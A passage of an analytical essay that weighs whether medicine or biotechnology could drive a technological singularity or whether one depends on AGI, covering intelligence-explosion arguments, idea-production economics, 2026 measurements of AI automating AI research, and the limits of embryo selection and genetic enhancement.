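# Could medicine or biotechnology drive a technological singularity, or does it depend on artificial general intelligence?

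## What a technological singularity is and what could drive one

A technological singularity is a proposed period in which technological progress speeds up further progress so much that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. The phrase goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with him about ever faster progress that seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in essays of 1983 and 1993. People who discuss a singularity usually have in mind one driven by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which older texts call strong AI and which means AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a skilled human can.

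Medicine and biotechnology are relevant because humans, who are biological, have done nearly all research so far. A treatment that made researchers much smarter, or kept them alive and working for centuries, would change the pace of research. Could that set off a singularity, or does one require AGI?

Part of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter by the futurist David Wood, makes the emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" part of the definition, which rules out biology as the driver whatever the laboratory evidence. Other enthusiasts use the same word but disagree about the mechanism. Long Now's *The Singularity*, a chapter of the book *The Clock of the Long Now*, describes some who expect tiny self-replicating machines to drive it and others who expect computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology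 to converge. The rest of the disagreement is about speed, which some arithmetic helps clarify.

### Three meanings of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term and sorts them into three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field). Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), had already divided them in much the same way. The case for biology as a driver of a singularity differs among the three groups.

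An intelligence explosion is a series of improvements in which each more capable mind builds the next one faster. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 with machines in mind, but Yudkowsky's statement of the core claim covers any technology that produces minds smarter than the smartest existing humans. His own example is people with brain-computer interfaces who use their increased intelligence to design better interfaces. Medicine could therefore qualify, but only if it raises intelligence, which a cure for cancer would not do, and if the people it improves go on to improve the medicine.

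The horizon meaning of the singularity comes from Vinge and concerns what we can foresee, with little to do with speed. His talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* defined the event as the point where we "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, after which events are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. A breeding programme that took two hundred years to produce such creatures would still bring about a singularity in this sense. In his 1983 essay, which Transpolitica quotes at length, Vinge expected the choice between silicon and DNA to make little difference to the final result.

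In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a looser meaning, a period of change so fast and deep that human life, including death, is "irreversibly transformed". In this sense, defeating disease and ageing is part of the singularity itself. Someone who uses the word this way can reasonably say that medicine will bring about much of the singularity, while someone who means an intelligence explosion can deny it, and the two may still agree on all the facts. Vinge would have denied it too. In his 1993 essay he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

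Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these three meanings support each other, but the strong versions contradict each other. If technology follows smooth curves, we can date its milestones decades ahead. We can't do that if superhuman minds are unpredictable, and if those minds speed up research, the old curves will be wrong anyway. The same problem applies to extending a trend in life expectancy or the price of gene sequencing through a singularity.

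### Vinge's four routes, one of them biological

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
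- Biological science might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The length of the list gave him confidence, since any one route would be enough. He said the first three depend on better computer hardware, and he based his forecast on hardware's progress. Because hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve", he concluded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He had no such curve for biology, and his forecast doesn't use the biological route.

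Ten years later, Vinge annotated the essay. In the annotated version, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he added directly under the remark about hardware that the fourth possibility also depends on it, "in an indirect way". He did not explain how, but presumably he was thinking of the computing needed to read genomes and work out what they do. If so, the biological route would not necessarily need AGI. A laboratory might need fast computers to compare a million genomes, but it could rely heavily on ordinary software while people did all the thinking.

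By 2010, Vinge no longer listed biology as a path to a singularity. The four paths in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) are AI, the amplification of human intelligence by computers, networks plus humanity, and a fine-grained web of sensors and processors that he called Digital Gaia. He told his audience that biological life has its virtues, but "in this context, biological life doesn't have legs". The notes for the talk contain no argument for this. The closest is his comment that the human side of networks stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

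Vinge's 1993 essay also argues, however, that building up from humans ought to be easier than working out what we are and then constructing a machine that is all of that, because nature has already solved the hardest development problems in us. He was writing about interfaces and networks, but the argument applies at least as well to genes. I think it would be the best short case for a biological start if difficulty were the only issue.

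### Driver, beneficiary, bottleneck

In this report, a field is the decisive driver if its progress would start the singularity and keep it going. A driver is easy to confuse with a beneficiary, which speeds up because something else has sped up, or a bottleneck, which holds everything else back. Medicine is a beneficiary in Vinge's essay, where immortality is among the things a good singularity would make achievable.

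*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models economic bottlenecks as "weak links". In the model, production requires many tasks that cannot replace one another, so the scarcest task limits total output even if output on every other task is unlimited. In preliminary simulations, automation on the historical pattern raises growth only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive.

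A field can hold more than one of these roles. AI might make biology run ten times faster, yet biology could still be the slowest part of the process. Biology might also start a singularity without sustaining it, if genetically enhanced researchers worked out how to build AGI.

Three tests help identify a driver. The feedback test is whether a field's output improves the process that produced it. Wood finds such a loop in all four of Vinge's routes. In the biological route, enhanced brains think more clearly and so design better enhancements. But such a loop can have little effect. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered how chip progress would change if Intel's engineers had much better or much worse computers on their desks. He guessed it wouldn't change much. A doubling that took eighteen months might take seventeen or nineteen, because the speed of those computers wasn't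 what limited the engineers.

Another factor is cycle time, the time one full turn of the loop takes. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare loops within AI development by cycle time. Software improvements have to wait for a new model to be trained, which they estimate takes about three months. Better chip designs take many months to reach factories and yield useful numbers of chips, and new chip factories take years to build. A loop that runs through human heredity has to wait for children to grow up.

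The last test is whether the gains shrink from one cycle to the next. According to Davidson and colleagues, if doubling the loop's inputs more than doubles its output, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If the output less than doubles, progress slows.

### What halving the generation time does

Suppose a generation of researchers needs two years to build a more capable successor, the successor needs one year to build the next, and so on, halving every time. Yudkowsky once sketched this series for AIs that design faster computers for themselves to run on, in a passage that the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* quotes. The total is

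2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Compare a loop in which every generation takes 25 years, roughly the time from one human birth to the next generation's.

| Generations completed | Time elapsed if each takes half as long as the last | Time elapsed if each takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 25 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 50 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 75 years |
| 4 | 3.75 years | 100 years |
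| 10 | 4 years less about a day and a half | 250 years |

The 25-year loop could still produce large gains. If each generation were twice as productive as its parents, productivity would grow sixteenfold in a century. That is exponential growth of about 2.8 percent a year. Income per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and that growth isn't generally considered a singularity.

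The ratio between cycles matters as much as the length of the first one. If the first cycle takes T years and each later cycle takes a fraction q of the one before, the whole series lasts T/(1 − q) years. With T at 2 and q at one half, the total is four years. With q at 0.9 it is twenty, and with q at 1 the series never ends. A biological loop that started at 25 years and halved each time would finish in 50, but its third generation would have to build its successors in about six years and its fifth in under two, which is less time than children take to grow up.

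Real machine loops also have a minimum cycle time. If no cycle could take less than three months, the halving would stop after three and a half years and the loop would then run four times a year. Growth would be fast and exponential, but it would have no end point. The machine loop would complete 29 generations in the first decade, while the human loop would be less than halfway through its first. Davidson and colleagues think the lags might shorten as AI improves. Yudkowsky's sketch gave a date of 2021. Its arithmetic was correct, but it started from AIs that already matched human researchers and assumed that only computing speed limited them.

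### The ideas equation

The series takes the shrinking cycles for granted. Economists have an equation for asking whether they would shrink, which in its usual form reads

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ.

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ (delta) sets the general level of their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Twice as many researchers find twice as much when λ = 1, but less than twice as much when λ is below 1, because some of their work overlaps.

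The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new knowledge. When φ is above zero, earlier discoveries help each researcher find more than a predecessor would have. When it is below zero, they leave new ideas harder to find. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares the first case to standing on the shoulders of earlier researchers and the second to fishing in a pond where the easy fish have already been caught.

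If the number of researchers stays constant, the value of φ determines how knowledge grows. At φ = 1, knowledge grows exponentially. Below 1, its growth rate keeps falling. Above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time, which is 50 years if φ = 2 and growth starts at 2 percent a year. Sandberg notes that growth theorists tend to choose equations that exclude this explosive case because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He replies that a model can describe the growth well until shortly before that date, so the infinity marks a change of regime that the model can't describe.

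Measured values of φ so far are well below 1. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses β (beta) for 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and reports a value of about 3 for the American economy, assuming λ = 1. That makes φ about −2. For computer chips β is only about 0.2, yet doubling chip density took 18 times as much research effort at the end of a roughly fifty-year period as it had in the early 1970s. For corn and soybeans β is 6 or 7. The studies Jones draws on found that ideas for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease were also getting harder to find.

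If β is 3, a tenfold increase in researchers immediately multiplies the growth rate by ten. The effect then wears off until growth is no faster than before, and in the long run the world has a little over twice the knowledge it would otherwise have had.

If L grows in proportion to A, as it might if better AI software let the same computers run more AI researchers, the two exponents add together and growth explodes when λ + φ exceeds 1. Equivalently, λ/β must exceed 1, which matches the doubling test that Davidson and colleagues use. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats this ratio as the central number in such models. The ratio for chips is about 5, but chip progress hasn't exploded because, until recently, faster chips did not lead to more chip designers. For the economy as a whole, the ratio is about one third, too low for explosive growth even if L did grow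 in proportion to A.

These numbers are uncertain. Erdil and colleagues found that researchers often cannot show statistically that any measure of effort explains progress better than assuming effort has no effect. It's also unclear what to count as output. A post on the Princeton CITP blog points out that computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, and suggests that health improves in the same unspectacular way. But Erdil and colleagues measure how much computing a chess program needs to reach a given standard, and by that measure the same history looks like rapid growth.

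Medicine could speed up research by making each researcher more productive instead of adding more researchers. Jones considers this effect for education. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5 percent and everyone gets twenty years of it, the total gain is fixed. For researcher quality to keep growing exponentially, people whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much per hour, and he sees essentially no evidence that they do. Genetic enhancement might escape this limit if each generation could add to what it inherited, but each addition would still take about 25 years.

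## How AI research could speed itself up

I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that machines could cause an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind and that people would never need to invent anything else.

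The argument doesn't cover how the first such machine would be built. Good thought its designers would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, so biology would have helped start the explosion. Developers have built today's leading AI systems mostly by training large networks on data, without waiting for a better understanding of the brain.

### Chalmers's three premises

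The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's passage into a formal argument. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI, before long.
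2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. The timescales are loose. Chalmers suggests that "before long" might mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. That is slow enough for a generation or two of genetically enhanced people to keep up.

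Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a physical system, so a detailed enough computer model of one (a brain emulation) should reproduce its thinking. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it too. Critics reply that the brain may do something no computer can, or that nobody has said what counts as success. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument in a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The written version defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice. The definitions may not matter much for an intelligence explosion, because if a machine does the work of an AI researcher, the loop can run whether or not anyone agrees to call the machine intelligent.

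The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use a method they can extend, so that more computing or a better learning procedure produces a more intelligent system. Ordinary human reproduction is his example of a method that isn't obviously extendible. The main worry is that a system trained on human writing might level off near the standard of the people who wrote it. In 2026, AI proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which counts against that worry, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

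The argument depends most on its third premise. An AI+ is better at designing AI than its human designers were, so it can build something better than itself, and so on. For these steps to add up to AI++, they must not shrink too fast. Chalmers called the assumption that they don't the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. If instead the first machine improved on its makers by 10 percent, the next improved on it by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on, infinitely many improvements would add up to only about 21 percent. Chalmers thought that denying proportionality was the most promising way to resist the argument. Two years later he recorded "a mild disappointment" that none of the 27 authors who had commented on the paper in a special journal issue concentrated on it.

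Economists and AI researchers have since taken up the same question with data, because proportionality is roughly what the ideas equation measures.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to reason better. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way of choosing training examples. Someone writes the code, trains a few small models with and without the change, and compares their scores. Most ideas fail at this stage. If one works, the team tries it on larger models, since gains at small scale sometimes vanish at large scale. If it still works, the team adds it to the main training run along with the other changes that passed.

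*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from the company that develops ChatGPT, describes the process in similar terms and adds less glamorous work, such as writing the tests that judge a model, building the software that runs large experiments, and catching bugs during training. A failure at any of these stages can hold up the whole loop. OpenAI sorts the work into six phases taken from the research organisation Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

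Researchers often call a successful change a compute multiplier. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with half the computing, the company can train as though it had twice as many chips. If a change halves the computing needed to run a finished model, chips that could run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher can run 20,000, and those copies then work on the next change.

Neither effect has a close equivalent in medicine. A better cancer drug doesn't increase the number of cancer researchers, and a better-educated generation still has to be born and raised. In AI, anyone with a spare chip can start another copy of a trained model, and the copy has the same knowledge without further training.

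Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that AI has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. But AI can speed up its own development well before then if it does some of the work.

### When growth runs away

In the ideas equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ, let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

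dA/dt = c A^(λ + φ),

where c is a constant. The growth rate is therefore c A^(λ + φ − 1). When λ + φ is above 1, it rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. Otherwise it stays level or falls, even though the number of researchers keeps increasing.

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, would go as follows.

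| λ + φ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

The first and last rows differ in the exponent, which researchers can barely measure. Most of them report the equivalent ratio r = λ/(1 − φ), which also has a threshold of 1. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, just below the threshold. Epoch's estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

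That range covers everything from a loop that dies out to one that runs away within a few cycles. At the median r of 1.2, if λ is 0.55, each doubling takes only about 6 percent less time than the one before, and ten doublings take 7.6 times as long as the first. The length of the first doubling then matters more than the acceleration. If replacing human researchers with AI cut a doubling from eight months to one, the next ten doublings would take less than eight months. Davidson and Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

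These estimates rest on limited data. Companies rarely publish how many people worked on an algorithm, and efficiency improvements are hard to separate from the growth in computing that accompanied them. The data also come from a period when the number of human researchers grew fairly steadily, so they include nothing like a sudden hundredfold increase in AI labour.

### How much AI research AI already does

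Two companies published measurements of their own automation in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps), and how it allocates its computing power.

For the first of these, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 narrow categories. One Claude model investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator placed it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.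 Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, but had full autonomy on none of it.

Claude is rating Claude here, which is an obvious weakness, but the rise is much too large for a slightly generous grader to explain. Even if the tasks in the 26 percent had once taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

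OpenAI uses an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for October. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46 percent without human help, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35 percent, up from 13 percent. They did best at monitoring training runs (79 percent) and worst at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent).

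These are real tasks that people wanted done, so in one respect they are better evidence than a benchmark. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may hand over harder work as agents improve, so the true gain in ability could be larger than the success rates suggest. The earlier OpenAI study dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well be the ones where nobody yet knows what a good result looks like. In that study, researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. According to a headline by Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI regards humans as "still central to AI development".

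There is also some evidence on AI's research judgement. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is closer to a senior researcher's work than writing code is, but a series of good next steps can still add up to research that wasn't worth doing.

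### Whether progress has sped up

A company can automate a lot of research without its models improving any faster, so the speed of improvement is the more informative measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure that speed, with access to internal benchmark scores, figures on computing and staffing, and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models' performance on well-specified tasks is probably improving about twice as fast as before.

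The public part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

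Readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its version of the index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, long before agents could do a day's research. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models and to training by trial and error. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so it already includes this faster growth, but another new technique could have caused a second speedup.

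Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply if AI did cause it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from better software and from more computing for training. If software supplied half the progress and the growth of computing hasn't changed, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software figure, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas have also been running out faster, Cotra estimates the labour speed-up today at about ten times.

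Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. People are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, which makes the match less impressive. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses five times as fast, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project in which it takes about eight times. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the fourfold speedup it had observed, or roughly forty times, but Greenblatt was very sceptical of that. The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can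 do when they are short of chips, and this shortage is also the most serious objection to a runaway loop.

### The limits on the loop

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

With the number of chips fixed, a hundred times as much labour makes progress about 13 times as fast. That is still a large speedup, but the true figure could be much lower, because the formula assumes that labour can substitute for chips without limit. If experiments are instead a weak link, in Jones and Tonetti's sense, then past some point additional AI researchers would just wait for chips and would not speed up progress.

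Tadepalli applies the model to Anthropic. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point is about computing power for experiments. AI is still part of the cause in his explanation, because it made the extra chips worth buying. However, part of the loop then depends on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

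With chips fixed, labour's exponent in Greenblatt's model is 0.55, so λ in the ideas equation is 0.55 and a runaway needs φ above 0.45. If better software also lets the same chips run proportionally more experiments, the number of experiments grows with A too. The exponents on labour and experiments then add up to 1, so any φ above zero is enough. Better software does allow more experiments if small models are a good guide to large ones. It doesn't if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and those models keep growing to use all the chips available.

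OpenAI's records show that in August, after it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Other model classes took up about 85 percent of the freed chips almost at once, as one would expect if researchers have more experiments to run than chips to run them on.

Training time is a separate limit. However many AI researchers there are, they can't use a new model until it is trained, and Davidson and colleagues allow about three months for that. More efficient software can shorten training if the company uses the gain for speed instead of a larger model. Some improvements also take effect without a new training run. For example, faster code for serving models would let the same chips run more AI researchers the day it went into use. OpenAI's agents did worst at this kind of work in October.

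Tasks that resist automation would limit how much AI could speed up research. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go no more than ten times as fast. At 99 percent, the limit would be a hundred times. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. This could slow the loop considerably just before full automation, when the remaining human tasks are those people find hardest to explain to a machine, such as deciding what is worth trying. The objection is weaker in the long run, because the set of such tasks has been shrinking quickly and nobody has identified one that must be done by people. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI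 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The last objection, that good ideas get harder to find, is certainly true of chips and medicine and probably true of AI. It doesn't settle anything by itself, because r already accounts for it. An r of 1.2 means that ideas are getting harder to find, but the number of researchers is growing fast enough to find them sooner anyway. The objection does imply that a one-off gain in productivity can't speed up progress permanently. Cotra explains that a company that wants to keep progressing at double speed, without buying chips faster, needs ever more help from AI.

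### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason for the change.

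Ege Erdil, whose estimates of r for Epoch AI appear above, expects it to take longer. In the November 27 debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts are for somewhat different events, and one chance in five within about two years is not negligible, but 2030 and 2040 are still about a decade apart. Much of that gap depends on how well progress in mathematics predicts progress in other work. A proof-checking program can test a proof at almost no cost, and an AI can try thousands of approaches in parallel. Testing a new AI training method requires training a model. Mathematics is a good precedent if AI research has been short of good ideas, but a poor one if it has been short of chips to test them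 on. The 2026 evidence moves the dates earlier under either view. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who is not a sceptic, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Extrapolating the newest trends gives earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's automation figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and approach full automation by the end of that year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. The automation figures cover six months and the acceleration data about a year, all from a single company. Both trends would slow if the remaining tasks were harder than the ones already automated.

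### AI as a driver

AI passes the feedback test more clearly than any other technology so far, because it produces software and research that are used directly to make AI. For now, this loop still depends on people. Globaia, summarising METR's assessment, says that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Running the loop without people would require AI that can do all of AI research. Such a system would not have to be AGI in the full sense, since it could know little about running a hospital, but it would need the judgement that OpenAI's researchers still supply.

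Each cycle of AI research improving AI takes only about one training run. A cycle that needs more chips or power stations takes a few years, which is still several times shorter than a human generation.

The evidence is divided on whether the gains shrink from one cycle to the next. The central estimates of r are close to 1, with wide margins of error on both sides, and a shortage of chips would lower the effective value. Good's explosion, in the strict sense, is therefore plausible but unproven. But even if the gains shrank slightly with each cycle, the loop could still transform research. In the top row of the table, where λ + φ is 0.8 and every doubling takes longer than the last, the thousandfold gain would take 20 months if the first doubling took one month instead of one year.

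## Raising human intelligence through genetics

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce makes the most direct case that biology could drive an intelligence explosion without AGI. He imagines people who edit their own genes to think better, use their improved minds to design further edits, and repeat the process. They would begin with single genes, move on to clusters, and eventually rewrite hundreds. Narrow AI, which does particular jobs such as simulating the effects of an edit, would help at every stage.

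Pearce's intelligence explosion depends on somatic editing, which changes the cells of someone already alive. An adult could try an edit, see its effects and try another, without waiting for a child to grow up. Pearce also expects parents to want germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos so that children inherit the result. But he says this is "not a Biosingularity", because he thinks gains that build up from parent to child would take hundreds or even thousands of years.

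Unfortunately for this argument, the evidence is much better for embryos than for adults.

### Enhancing adults

Pearce's main example is the "Doogie mouse." In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice learned better but also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same genetic change could also add a pain-dulling variant of another gene, and he admits that such adjustments would soon multiply.

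The mice had their extra genes from the start of life, so their brains developed with them. An adult human has about 86 billion neurons that are already connected. Pearce expected that machines would soon be able to load new genes into up to 100,000 cells at a time, which is a tiny fraction of that number. Some of the variants that raise intelligence presumably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult would be too late.

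A biohacker would also struggle to find out whether an edit had worked. Pearce concedes that proper trials of genetic enhancement would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them, so he expects enthusiasts to go ahead without trials. But when one person takes an IQ test twice, thirty days apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique by the geneticist Sasha Gusev in The Infinitesimal. Nobody could tell a three-point improvement from luck by testing one person. A study with a good chance of detecting it would need about 175 treated people and as many untreated ones. Without such trials, biohackers wouldn't know which edits had helped, so the loop of enhancement couldn't accelerate.

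Drugs are easier to test but, as Pearce says, they wear off and their benefits don't accumulate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that drugs could do much anyway. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he argues that the brain depends on a delicate balance, especially while the embryo develops, and is unlikely to improve much if "simply flooded with some extraneous potion".

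Bostrom also thinks brain implants carry health risks and are unlikely to lead to superintelligence, according to *SRG 4*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book. A healthy person can already read a computer's answers on a screen without surgery. And if the computer connected to the implant did the difficult thinking, the result would be AI linked to a person, which would be little evidence that biology could drive a singularity.

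### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos that a couple could have had anyway, without changing any genes. Doctors stimulate the woman's ovaries, collect the eggs and fertilise them in the laboratory. After the embryos have grown for a few days, a technician removes a few cells from each and reads their DNA. Clinics have long done this to avoid diseases caused by a single gene.

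Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so a clinic choosing among embryos needs a polygenic score. Geneticists compare the DNA and intelligence test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a higher or lower result. A computer calculates each embryo's score by adding up the estimates for the variants that embryo carries. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score first, and the next highest if the pregnancy fails.

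The expected gain over picking an embryo at random, in IQ points, is

gain = 15 × e(n) × √(h²/2).

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely IQs spread around the average of 100. The term h² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. It is halved because genetic variance among the children of one couple is about half that in the population. The last factor, e(n), is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

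Gusev estimates from studies of siblings that a score based on common variants could predict at most 14 percent of the variation in IQ. At that limit, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points (15 × 1.54 × √0.07). The existing score he cites, from 2022, predicts 4.9 percent, which would reduce the gain to 3.6 points.

| Embryos | e(n) | Gain if the score predicts 4.9% | Gain if it predicts 14% |
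|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.6 | 12.9 |

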